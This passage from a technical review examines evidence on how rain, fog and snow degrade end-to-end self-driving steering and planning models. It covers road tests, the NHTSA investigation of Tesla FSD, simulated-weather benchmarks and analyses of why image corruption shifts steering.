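A better way to compare the sensors is to give both kinds of data to the same type of network, as Tampuu, Aidla and colleagues (2022) at the University of Tartu did in *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving*. They trained networks similar to DAVE-2 on 460 kilometres of driving, mostly on gravel roads from Rally Estonia, including some in heavy rain. One set of networks received camera images, and the other received image-like LiDAR data that recorded distance, reflected laser light and background light.

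The networks then steered a Lexus along a 4.3-kilometre track in both directions, at 80% of the speed a human had driven. A safety driver took over whenever the car seemed to be in danger. In cloudy spring weather, one camera network needed two interventions over the whole distance, and another, trained in the same way, needed four. This difference is another reason to be careful with tests of a single network.

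The LiDAR networks drove about 4,000 metres per intervention in autumn, and only slightly less at night. On snow, the distance fell to between 226 and 425 metres. The camera networks immediately steered off the road both at night and on snow. At first sight, this is strong evidence that unfamiliar weather can make a camera-based network fail on a real road.

However, a software fault had swapped the red and blue channels of the camera images in those tests, so the networks were dealing with wrong colours as well as darkness or snow. Tampuu and colleagues expected similar results with correct colours, judging by how networks with the same fault drove in other tests. But they never ran the corrected networks in winter or at night, so the failures are weak evidence about weather.

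The Tartu team also looked for a better way to predict driving ability from recordings. They had noticed that jerky steering often came just before an intervention. A measure of how smoothly the predicted steering changed over time correlated with driving ability as strongly as the average error did. Smoothness might not reveal a problem like the Passat's in real rain, when the network's jitter was no higher than in normal weather.

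None of the Tartu tests measured the effect of rain. The only rain was very light and fell during some of the LiDAR runs in autumn. *Multimodal End-to-End Learning for Autonomous Steering in Adverse Road and Weather Conditions* (2020) did not measure it either, because its networks were built for bad weather but tested on public roads in clear sunshine. Even in sunshine, the networks made frequent mistakes. On a road with unclear lane markings, the camera network needed 21 interventions and the LiDAR network 14.

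### Water on the windscreens of production cars

For *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021), engineers at the American Automobile Association (AAA) fitted four production cars with nozzles that sprayed a litre of water per minute over the windscreen while the wipers ran. By a rough estimate, an ordinary windscreen would collect about that much at the test speed in rain of 10 to 15 mm/h. The asphalt stayed dry, so neither poor grip nor reflections from the road could affect the results.

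The cars drove at 72 km/h in a marked lane 3.7 metres wide, and the test driver touched the wheel only lightly. Each car made four runs with water and four without. AAA found that a car crossed the lane marking in 11 of the 16 wet runs (69%).

| Car (2020 model) | Lane keeping with water on the windscreen |
|---|---|
| Buick Enclave | Wandered from side to side, as it did when dry, but further and more often |
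| Hyundai Santa Fe | Kept too far left at first, then drove much as it did when dry |
| Toyota RAV4 | Left the lane in two of four runs |
| Volkswagen Tiguan | Left the lane in all four runs |

The Toyota also left the lane in one of its four dry runs, so water was not the only cause of lane departures. AAA's key findings include no overall dry figure to compare with the 69%. Water had the clearest effect on the Volkswagen, which failed every wet run.

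AAA also tested automatic emergency braking with a stationary dummy car in the lane. With water on the windscreen, 17% of runs at 40 km/h and 33% at 56 km/h ended in a collision. These results come from three of the cars, because the Volkswagen's emergency braking relied only on radar, which the engineers did not spray. The percentages would fit two and four collisions in 12 runs. These tests measured braking and are not evidence about steering.

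AAA recorded no collisions and no harm to lane keeping with insects and dirt on the windscreen, but mud stopped the Passat's network in all three runs. The amount and position of the dirt may explain the difference as much as the software does.

AAA describes lane keeping as a system that uses cameras to track lane markings. This is closer to the older, modular approach than to an end-to-end network, so AAA's test results can't be used to estimate how often end-to-end systems fail in rain. They are good evidence that water on the windscreen can disrupt camera-based steering without any change to the road. A lane-keeping system may also stop steering when it loses the markings. If that happened in the tests, the car would have drifted out of the lane without the system giving a wrong command.

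### The US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The tests above involved research networks or older driver-assistance systems. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a newer, camera-only system that customers use on public roads. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is investigating how FSD behaves in poor visibility.

The investigation began in October 2024 with four reported crashes. In one of them, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, from CarComplaints.com. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), a more detailed stage of investigation. The document opening that analysis, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, in which one person died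 and one was injured. NHTSA also plans to examine six more recent incidents that may be related.

The alleged defect is in FSD's degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when conditions have made the cameras unreliable and warn the driver in time. Tesla introduced the system in 2021, when it began removing radar from its cars. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

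Tesla began to develop an update in June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash that had happened in November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. When NHTSA closed the first stage of its investigation, it did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. In the closing document, NHTSA also refers to a "direct photon-counting" method that Tesla has described as eliminating the problem of glare.

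NHTSA's July 2026 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, such as glare, fog and airborne dust. According to a footnote, windscreen wipers may clear "general rain". Ordinary rain is therefore largely outside the investigation, although spray or a downpour that the wipers can't clear might fall within the definition.

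EA26002 concerns missed hazards and late or absent warnings. It does not record rain making a car steer wrongly, and the published documents do not report how the steering changed in any of the crashes. They also do not yet show how many of the cars were running an end-to-end system. The fatal crash in November 2023 happened before customers received version 12, which Tesla described as using an end-to-end network on city streets. The regulator has asked for the software version involved in each crash.

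In the letter, NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. It also asks about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still described EA26002 as an engineering analysis and mentioned no resulting recall.

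### What crash records can and cannot show

The investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles, including any that have never driven in fog with FSD switched on, so dividing the nine crashes by that number would not give a failure rate. A useful rate would require the distance FSD has driven in each kind of weather. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not for a breakdown by weather.

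NHTSA also believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of crashes. In a separate audit, NHTSA (2025) asked why Tesla had submitted crash reports late. Tesla blamed a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA's list of consumer complaints behind EA26002, *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026), is empty, and the investigation relies on reports from Tesla and the media.

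Near misses are even harder to count, because if rain makes a car drift and the driver corrects it, there is no crash to report. Crash records therefore leave out most of the steering errors that road tests are designed to find. On the Tartu track, for example, the driver's correction would have counted as an intervention.

Investigators may not know whether a car's self-driving system was on when it crashed. After a Tesla hit a parked police car in California on 13 October 2026, the driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not independently confirmed this, according to Digital Trends. They could use the car's logs to check whether FSD was on, but not to determine what the car would have done on the same road in clear weather.

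For each crash, NHTSA has requested video, vehicle logs and drawings of the path that FSD planned, which could still bring an investigation close to explaining a steering error. If these showed the planned path bending away from a clearly visible road, they would be much stronger evidence than a crash report that only mentions fog. Engineers could then run the same video through the software with the fog or glare digitally reduced and check whether the path changed, though the edited images would have the same realism problems as artificial rain.

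Crash records also cover how ordinary drivers respond, which the road tests leave out. The safety drivers in Estonia were watching for mistakes and knew that they might have to take over at any moment. NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine Tesla crashes may not have known that poor visibility had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard.

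## Benchmarks of newer end-to-end models in simulated bad weather

Most of the tests so far used small networks that output a single steering value. The path-planning models in recent weather benchmarks have between 11 million and 10 billion weights, compared with 250,000 in DAVE-2, and some also write a sentence explaining the plan. Simulated snow, rain and fog still make nearly all of them plan worse paths, but the size of the effect varies widely between models, and even between papers on the same model.

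### How researchers score a planned path

Most papers report L2 error and collision rate. *RoCA* (2025) defines L2 error as the distance in metres between the planned positions and those of the human driver, and collision rate as the percentage of plans that hit another vehicle. Researchers usually measure each at one, two and three seconds and average the three values. Software draws a box around each vehicle to detect collisions. In the version that *MomWorld* (2026) uses, a plan counts as a collision at three seconds if the planned car's box overlaps another at any moment up to then. The other vehicles keep to their recorded paths, so they never brake for the planned car.

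A low L2 error is weak evidence that a planner can perceive the road. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) notes that L2 favours planners that start from the car's measured speed and acceleration. A car travelling at 10 metres per second on a straight road will be about 30 metres further on in three seconds, which a planner can calculate without a camera. If the L2 error stays low in rain, the network may have handled the rain well or hardly used the image.

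NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recordings of real driving, scores the plan in a different way. As *SimWAM* (2026) describes, its software simulates the planned path for four seconds, without any reaction from other road users, and combines five checks into one score:

$$\mathrm{PDMS}=\mathrm{NC}\cdot\mathrm{DAC}\cdot\frac{5\,\mathrm{EP}+5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}$$

NC stands for causing no collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for keeping enough time before a possible collision, and C for comfort. Each lies between 0 and 1. A plan that leaves the road has a DAC of 0, so its total score is 0 however smooth it is. A plan that stays on the road safely and comfortably but makes only 60% of the possible progress scores 0.83. An extended version, EPDMS, adds checks for lane keeping, driving direction and traffic lights, and ignores a violation if the human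 driver committed the same one.

In NAVSIM's basic form, the model plans once and never receives the view that its plan would lead to, so this is not a closed-loop test, although some papers call it one. NAVSIM's score is still a better guide than L2 because it tracked closed-loop driving performance much more closely in the comparison of published systems described earlier.

### Collision rates on nuScenes-C

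The nuScenes recordings come from Boston and Singapore. A corrupted edition, nuScenes-C, applies 27 kinds of damage at five severities to the validation images. Song, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *GraphWorld*, used three of the 27: snow, rain and fog. Their planner, also called GraphWorld, builds on an existing one called SparseDrive and adds a learned model of how nearby vehicles interact with the car. These are the average collision rates, in percent:

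| Planner | Original images | Snow | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| MomAD | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| GraphWorld | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

A rate of 0.16 means 16 collisions in 10,000 plans. The four planners are almost equal on the original images, but bad weather roughly doubles GraphWorld's collision rate and quadruples SparseDrive's. A good score in ordinary conditions is therefore weak evidence of how a planner will do in bad weather.

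These rates rest on small counts, because the validation set has only about 6,000 samples. If each figure comes from one pass through it, GraphWorld had about 10 collisions in rain and 5 on the original images, while SparseDrive had about 19 and 5. The samples are half a second apart, so several collisions may come from the same moment on the road. GraphWorld and MomAD differ by about one collision in rain. *MomWorld* reports a lead of 0.02 percentage points over its closest rival at three seconds, which is also about one collision, and its figures for rival models come from earlier papers, not new runs.

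Papers also report different results for the same planner. For SparseDrive in snow, *DIVER* (2025) gives a collision rate of 0.17%, while Song and colleagues give 0.30%. The lower figure equals GraphWorld's result, so GraphWorld's advantage in snow depends on which measurement of SparseDrive is right. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) report 0.49% in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, but they used only the highest severity. In fog, however, their figure is the lowest of the three, at 0.12% against 0.32% and 0.36%. The results probably differ partly because the papers used different software to simulate the weather, which makes any ranking of weather types on these benchmarks doubtful.

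Fang and colleagues tested six planners with their published weights. They wanted to find out whether a model can adapt during a drive, but they also report how the unadapted models performed:

| Planner | Weights | L2, original | L2, snow | Collisions, original | Collisions, fog | Collisions, snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 11 million | 3.28 m | 7.69 m | 1.61% | 5.38% | 6.58% |
| CoIRL-AD | 51 million | 0.63 m | 0.64 m | 0.18% | 0.36% | 0.53% |
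| SparseDrive | 86 million | – | 0.85 m | – | 0.12% | 0.49% |
| DiffusionDrive | 92 million | 0.57 m | 1.03 m | 0.08% | 0.12% | 0.40% |
| DistillDrive | 97 million | 0.58 m | 0.97 m | 0.07% | 0.12% | 0.44% |
| UniAD | 132 million | 0.94 m | 1.18 m | 0.29% | 0.32% | 0.97% |

The table omits SparseDrive's results on the original images because the team scored them by a different convention. Severe snow multiplied the other five planners' collision rates by three to six. Fog did much less harm to most of them.

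In snow, CoIRL-AD's collision rate tripled while its L2 error rose by one centimetre, which shows that L2 error can miss such an increase. The model's plans may depend mostly on the car's recent motion, which would keep them close to the recorded path on average even when snow hides a vehicle ahead.

These planners were also trained on more rain than the Udacity models, because nuScenes includes the real rainy drives that Tremblay and colleagues examined. Those drives show no visible streaks, so a planner trained on nuScenes may perform better on a real wet day than on images with streaks added. The "original" images used to score it probably already include some wet roads.

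### The same street in a different style

*The Constant Eye* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind GSRAIN) introduces navdream, a benchmark designed to show more convincing weather than an overlay gives, without changing the street. The image generator Flux redrew each of 2,304 NAVSIM scenes in ten styles, giving 23,040 test cases. The styles include heavy rain, heavy snow, dust and low sun, as well as an old photograph and a toy-like simulator.

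The team kept five of the styles and 60% of the scenes for testing. The published scores combine the five styles, so they don't show how much harm rain does by itself.

| Planner | How it finds a path | EPDMS, original | EPDMS, redrawn | Relative drop | Plans leaving the drivable area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | Predicts one path directly | 84.5 | 76.0 | 10.1% | 7.6%, rising to 12.5% |
| DiffusionDrive | Refines rough candidate paths | 87.3 | 80.4 | 7.9% | 5.6%, rising to 10.0% |
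| GTRS-Dense | Scores many ready-made paths | 87.9 | 82.9 | 5.8% | 1.9%, rising to 3.6% |

The last column is the closest these benchmarks come to measuring steering. Every planner left the drivable area 1.6 to 1.9 times as often when the street looked different. In one snowy scene, LTF's planned path ran into the kerb.

GTRS-Dense's progress score also fell, from 81.8 to 75.9, while the other two models lost only about 1.5 points each. In one scene, it planned hardly any movement. The pooled score does not distinguish between a model that sensibly slows down in heavy snow and one that wrongly stops because the image resembles an old photograph.

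Flux, like any image generator, might have moved the edge of the road. Wang and colleagues rely on it to keep the layout, and another of their results supports this. They built versions of all three planners around a pre-trained image network with frozen weights, and these lost no more than 1% on the same redrawn images. If the roads had moved much, those versions would have driven off them too. Most of the drop in the ordinary planners must therefore come from the change in appearance.

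### Drivers built on language models

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compares three driving systems based on such models with two ordinary planners on nuScenes images, with snow, fog and rain overlays at three severities. The paper's own model can also use LiDAR and radar, but the version in this table uses only cameras, like the others. The table gives average collision rates in percent.

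| Model | Language model | Original images | Snow | Fog | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | No | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| VAD | No | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| DriveVLM | Yes | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| OpenEMMA | Yes | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| RoboDriveVLM | Yes | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Liao and colleagues conclude that the language-based drivers are more robust to damaged images. RoboDriveVLM is the best evidence, because its collision rate rose only slightly in rain while UniAD's more than quadrupled. OpenEMMA's steadiness is less impressive, because it collided about as often on the original images as UniAD did in rain. UniAD's largest rise in bad weather was about fivefold, in snow. Liao and colleagues also attribute a ninefold rise to extreme weather, but that figure is for motion blur.

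The comparison isn't entirely fair. The team had to rebuild DriveVLM and OpenEMMA themselves. They gave DriveVLM the car's path over the previous two seconds, and OpenEMMA the car's speed and curvature over the previous five seconds. The weather overlays do not affect this information, so a model that relies on it will look robust.

A test by Fang and colleagues gives some independent support for the conclusion. When they added severe noise to NAVSIM images, the score of DriveVLA-W0, a planner that combines vision, language and action, fell only from 87.1 to 86.1, while six other planners lost between 3 and 14 points. But the test used noise rather than weather, and language may not be the reason DriveVLA-W0 lost less. Vision-language models train on huge and varied collections of images before they train on any driving data, and that variety alone might make them more robust.

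### Whether the explanation changes with the path

A driver that explains itself might reveal that it has misread the road. Liao and colleagues did not test this, since they never compared the written reasoning in clear and bad weather. They counted invalid outputs, which are answers that contain no usable path, and included them in a measure of how much the error grew:

$$\mathrm{MCL2}=\frac{\mathrm{L2}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{L2}_{\text{clean}}}\left(1+\frac{\text{invalid outputs}}{\text{samples}}\right)$$

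The version of RoboDriveVLM with all its sensors gave no invalid answers in snow, fog or rain. It always produced a path, so no one could use the number of invalid answers to detect a bad path.

*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) compared the explanations a driving model gave before and after its input images were damaged. The model, Alpamayo R1, has 10 billion weights, plans 64 points over 6.4 seconds, and writes a short reason for the plan. It was run on 1,996 driving scenes, first with the original images and then with eight kinds of damage, including two kinds of fog but no rain. An explanation counted as changed if even one word was different. This is strict, but a looser similarity score barely dropped when the explanation switched from keeping distance behind a car to driving on because the road was clear.

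| Condition | Average distance from the human path | Explanations that changed | Paths that shifted by more than "5 m" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.00 m | – | – |
| Mild noise | 2.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |
| Darkness | 2.06 m | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Severest noise | 2.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |

The "5 m" in the last column almost certainly combines the differences at all 64 points, rather than giving a distance on the road. The paper's formula squares these differences, adds them up and takes the square root, so a shift of 5 metres corresponds to a typical difference of 5/√64, or about 0.6 metres, at each point. A rough check supports this reading. The average shift over all eight conditions was about 10 metres, but the planned paths lay only 2.0 to 2.3 metres from the human path on average, so two of them could be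 at most about 4.3 metres apart. Priyadershi and Frtunikj write that a shift of 5 metres is enough to cross several lanes at highway speed, which greatly overstates its effect. The shift also includes differences in speed, so a plan to brake earlier counts as much as a plan to swerve.

Explanations and paths tend to change together. When the explanation changed, the path shifted by an average of 21.8 metres, or about 2.7 metres per point. When it stayed the same, the average shift was 4.1 metres, or 0.5 per point. Across the averages for the eight conditions, the correlation between the two kinds of change was 0.99, mostly because worse damage increases both. Across individual scenes it was 0.53, which accounts for 28% of the variation in the shift. In heavy fog, 40% of the paths that shifted by more than the limit had exactly the same explanation as before.

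Some of the changes may have little to do with the weather, because Alpamayo generates its words partly at random. Resetting the random seed makes each run repeatable, but a tiny change in the image can still change one word, and the rest of the sentence and the path may then change too. Mild noise that had no significant effect on accuracy changed 18.1% of the explanations, slightly more than light fog did. Running the original images again with another seed would show how often the explanations change through randomness alone.

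The model's explanations also described the lane ahead as clear in equally confident wording whether the images were good or damaged, so a person reading them would have no hint of the damage.

### The recorded drive as the correct answer

Apart from NAVSIM's score, these benchmarks compare a plan made in simulated fog with what a human driver did without the fog, so they penalise a planner for slowing down. If the human drove at 10 metres per second and the planner chooses 8, the planned car is 2, 4 and 6 metres behind the recorded one after one, two and three seconds. The average L2 error is then 4 metres, nearly four times UniAD's error of 1.03 metres in Fang and colleagues' severe fog.

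Collision rates have a similar problem, because a recorded car behind the planned one will hit it if the planned car slows down. NAVSIM handles this better because it counts only collisions for which the planned car is to blame, and a slower plan loses only part of its progress score.

Nearly all of this evidence is also open-loop, which limits what it shows about how safely these planners drive. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that open-loop results in dangerous traffic did not track the closed-loop safety of SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. Fang and colleagues describe one closed-loop run in which UniAD, driving with corrupted images, scraped a car that was cutting in. They compare it with a run of their adapted model, not with a run on clean images, so the corruption may not have caused the scrape.

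### Whether larger models are sturdier

Model size alone explains little about performance in bad weather. Among the six planners that Fang and colleagues tested, the smallest was by far the worst, but there is no clear pattern above 50 million weights. UniAD, the largest, had the highest collision rate of the remaining five in snow, although its rate had risen by less than DiffusionDrive's or DistillDrive's. In heavy fog, Alpamayo's error rose by less than 5% and UniAD's by about 10%, but the two models were tested in different fog on different roads and planned over different lengths of time.

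None of these benchmarks fairly tests the effect of model size, which would require training small and large versions of one design on the same recordings, with the same sensors, and comparing them in the same weather. The closest to a controlled comparison is by Wang and colleagues, who kept the size fixed by using one pre-trained image network in two versions of the same planner. The planner lost 7.5% of its score on the redrawn images when they trained the network further on driving data, but only 2.2% when they left its weights unchanged. Both versions scored the same on the original images, so the difference in robustness came from how the network was trained, not its size.

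## Analysis of the networks: why rain shifts the steering, and what can be proved

The experiments so far measure how far bad weather moves the steering, but mostly don't explain why. Four causes are plausible, and more than one can apply at once: too little bad weather in the training data, reliance on features that often accompany the road edge rather than on the edge itself, sensitivity to fine texture, and an output that cannot represent uncertainty. In each case, the small effects of many pixels add up to the deviation.

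### How small pixel changes add up

For a small change to the image, the steering deviation is approximately

$$f(x+\delta)-f(x)\approx\sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change in input value $i$, and the gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the change in steering per unit change in that value. DAVE-2 receives an image of 200 by 66 pixels with three channels, or 39,600 values. If every gradient has magnitude 0.0001 and the rain changes every value by 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, each change shifts the steering by only 0.000005.

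These effects add up to about 0.2 if they all have the same sign. If the signs are random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of values, giving 199 × 0.000005, or about 0.001. If these totals are steering-wheel angles in radians, the first would take a car about 24 centimetres off course in ten metres, and the second about a millimetre.

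An adversarial perturbation reaches the larger figure because the search picks each change to match the sign of the gradient. Camera noise produces a total close to the smaller one. Rain can produce a total between the two, because its changes aren't chosen to mislead the network, but neighbouring pixels change together. A drop brightens or darkens a whole patch, and haze lightens nearly all the asphalt. If the changes come in blocks of 100 values, and the gradient keeps one sign within each block, there are 396 independent effects of 0.0005 each. They typically add up to about 0.01, ten times the figure for random signs. A slight overall imbalance gives a larger total, 0.04 if 60% of the effects push left and 40% push right.

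The recordings from the Passat are consistent with this explanation. Lambertenghi and colleagues measured an average MSE of 0.02 for speckle noise and 0.10 for Gaussian noise, against 1.26 for rain streaks and 1.27 for sun glare. But they did not make the changes equal in size, so rain and glare may have produced larger errors only because they altered the pixels more.

Fog can also be adversarial. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn (2020)* describes fog generated to shift a network's steering by at least a set amount, so its results are evidence about worst-case fog rather than ordinary fog.

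The approximation is inaccurate for large changes. If it held for thick fog, doubling the fog would always double the deviation. On the Passat recordings, the error usually grew with severity, but for artificial lightning and a zigzag overlay it was largest at a middle setting.

### Too little bad weather in training

The clearest evidence that training data matters comes from comparing networks that differ mainly in that data. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) trained two small steering networks for each of two roads in the CARLA simulator. One network in each pair was trained only on clear images, the other on images of clear weather, fog, night and low sun. They then had each network drive in the three difficult conditions. The networks trained only on clear images left the lane in five of the six combinations of road and condition, while those with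 varied training never did. The networks with varied training were also two to three times as large, which may explain some of the difference.

On the Passat, the copy of the network that completed every run in real rain had the same size and architecture as the original, so the architecture did not make failure inevitable. Its extra training images did not closely resemble real weather, which suggests that variety may matter more than an exact imitation of rain.

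*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number (2026)* also supports this. It compares small driving networks with ones that use features from foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of data. When three factors such as season, weather and time of day changed at once, one small network's accuracy fell from 100% to 49%, while three networks with foundation-model features stayed between 85% and 90%. Moderate rain or snow alone did relatively little harm, but darkness and dense city scenes did much more. Dim light may therefore cause some of the loss of accuracy on rainy days.

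Unfamiliarity does not explain which way a network will steer, however. That depends on what it uses to find the road.

### Cues that accompany the road edge

In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017), Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues at NVIDIA and elsewhere looked for these cues inside PilotNet, the later name for DAVE-2. They averaged the filter outputs in each convolutional layer to map where that layer was active. They then enlarged the last layer's map, multiplied it by the map of the layer below, and repeated this until they reached the camera image. Only regions active in every layer stayed bright.

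On a marked road, the method highlighted the lane lines and the bottoms of other cars, but not a line from a pedestrian crossing. It highlighted parked cars on a street without markings and the grass at the edge of another road. Human drivers use these cues too, but spray can hide the bottom of a car, and a reflection on wet asphalt can add a bright line where there is no paint.

The team checked whether the highlighted regions controlled the steering by shifting them sideways in 200 images and leaving the rest in place. The steering changed almost as much as when the whole image moved. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

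The test is imprecise because the team first enlarged each region by 30 pixels. If those are pixels of the network's input, which is only 66 pixels high, a bright point becomes a patch covering nearly the full height of the image. In that case, the result shows that the area around the road matters, but it is weak evidence that the network relies on the bottom of a car rather than the asphalt beside it. The maps also leave out the fully connected layers, so they don't show whether a region pushes the steering left or right.

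A small region of the image can still be important. In *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo (2024)*, researchers blacked out the pixels that a similar method had highlighted, at most about 5% of the image, and the agent's performance in the racing game dropped sharply. A raindrop on the lens could have a similar effect if it covered an important region.

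A network's steering depends on where features appear in the image as well as how visible they are. Tampuu and colleagues found that moving the crop of their LiDAR images by a single pixel made the car take a noticeably different position on the road. Some response to a sideways shift is correct, because the image also shifts when the car points in a slightly different direction. But a water drop that bends light can displace the road edge in the same way, and the network may then steer to correct an error that does not exist.

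Some networks have an attention mechanism, which produces a map of the image regions they weight most heavily. In principle, comparing these maps in wet and dry weather would show whether rain draws weight away from the road. The closest experiment, in *Depth Matters (2025)*, uses Gaussian noise instead of rain. It measures how similar the attention maps of several steering models remain under the noise, and reports that one model kept driving without a crash after the noise variance tripled. This is weak evidence about rain, because the effects of random noise tend to cancel out.

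Attention maps can also mislead. *Attentional Bottleneck (2020)* includes cases where the map did not show the true cause of a driving decision. Gradients would give the direction of each pixel's effect, but *A Survey of End-to-End Driving (2020)* found no notable use of gradient-based analysis in the field.

Newer models also learn shortcuts. Many networks for CARLA receive target points, which are positions along the route in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models (2023)* reports that the networks learn to steer straight towards the next point. This brings the car back to the lane centre when the point is close, but can cause catastrophic errors when the point is far away. Target points, like the car's measured speed, stay the same in rain, so they can make a network look robust.

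### Fine texture and coarse brightness

Rain changes an image at several scales. One can describe any image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry broad changes in brightness, and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. Haze mainly alters the low frequencies, while thin streaks add high frequencies and blur removes them.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested how much image classifiers depend on high and low frequencies. A network still classified over 50% of images correctly when severe filtering left only high-frequency detail that people could barely see. Accuracy was over 30% when only low frequencies remained and the images were little more than blobs of colour. The team then added wave patterns of one frequency at a time to ordinary images. A normally trained network was highly sensitive to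 all but the lowest frequencies, so fine rain streaks would be a likely source of error.

Training a network to handle one kind of image damage can make it handle another kind worse. Adding noise to the training images made the classifiers less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to fog and low contrast. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, also made them more sensitive to fog and low contrast, and cut accuracy on the most severe loss of contrast from 86% to 55%.

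Frequency is only part of the explanation. Yin and colleagues also trained a network with random noise that had the same average frequencies as fog. Its accuracy in the thickest fog was 46%, compared with 74% for a normally trained network. The noise does not reproduce the way fog lowers contrast, which depends on the scene.

*How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers (2022)* treats a network's gradients as a map of pixel importance. If a steering network's map varied slowly across the image, the effects of a broad patch of haze would mostly have the same sign and add up. If the map's sign alternated from pixel to pixel, the effects of haze would cancel, but a fine streak could line up with pixels of the same sign and still shift the steering.

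Two filters applied to the Passat recordings roughly test whether a steering network relies on coarse or fine image detail. Removing fine detail gave an average MSE of 0.19, and keeping mainly edges and fine detail gave 0.10. Both are far below the 1.26 for rain streaks, which add a false pattern to the image. At least at the strengths used, the network could apparently steer by either kind of information, so lost texture is unlikely to explain most of its reaction to streaks.

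### One number for every situation

Training with mean squared error gives a network a particular way of handling doubt. Suppose many training frames look the same to the network but have different correct answers. The single output that minimises the error is their average:

$$\hat y=\arg\min_c\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c-y_i)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i$$

If half the frames need a steering value of −0.2 to go left around an obstacle and half need 0.2 to go right, the average is zero and the car hits the obstacle. The controller also receives zero on a clear, straight road, so it can't detect the error from that value.

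When rain hides a bend, the frames compatible with what is still visible may include left bends, right bends and a great deal of straight road, since most driving is straight. *Arguing Machines (2017)* reports that the data had to be rebalanced because the network would otherwise have favoured small steering angles. On this account, rain should make a car turn too little.

*Enhancing autonomous vehicle safety in rain (2024)* found this pattern in simulation. In light rain, the network predicted smaller steering angles than the bends needed. In heavy rain, it did not steer in response to bends at all, and its error was more than twice that in light rain.

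With real drops, the Passat oversteered in two runs out of three, which averaging cannot explain. The formula describes what a network should do with ambiguous images like those in its training data. When an image is unlike any of them, the output need not move towards the average. *DeepRoad*'s counts for Autumn also include jumps of more than 40 degrees, which look nothing like a shift towards straight ahead.

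### Whether past frames help

A network that receives earlier frames has an advantage in rain because a lane edge hidden by a drop now may have been visible half a second ago. Falling streaks also change position between frames, while the road moves predictably.

But past frames also show what the driver was just doing. Steering barely changes in a twentieth of a second, so a network can score well on recordings by working out the previous command and repeating it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories (2020)* calls this the copycat problem. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning (2019)* reports a case where access to the car's past path improved the score on recordings but made actual driving much worse.

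This makes open-loop rain tests a poor way to judge the value of memory. The earlier frames in a recording come from a human driver who stayed on course. A copycat network could keep producing good angles in artificial rain, because the motion between frames still reveals the human's steering. When the network drives the car, the earlier frames reflect its own mistakes, and it may repeat them. *Arguing Machines* found that earlier frames reduced the steering error on recorded data, but a copycat network would show the same improvement.

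Some of the harm may come from something other than the content of the earlier frames. *MOON (2026)*, which studies navigation by language instructions, reports that most of the harm from past frames remained when researchers replaced them with copies of the current frame or with noise.

The results for the other two networks in *DeepRoad* give little support to its suggestion that Autumn failed because it doesn't use past frames. Chauffeur does use them, but it had more inconsistencies than Rwightman at every bound, and over 14 times as many in snow at the 10-degree bound. Rwightman's design is unpublished, so its good results don't show whether using past frames helps. Autumn and Chauffeur both ranked above Rwightman in Udacity's competition, another sign that accuracy in dry weather does not guarantee stability in bad weather.

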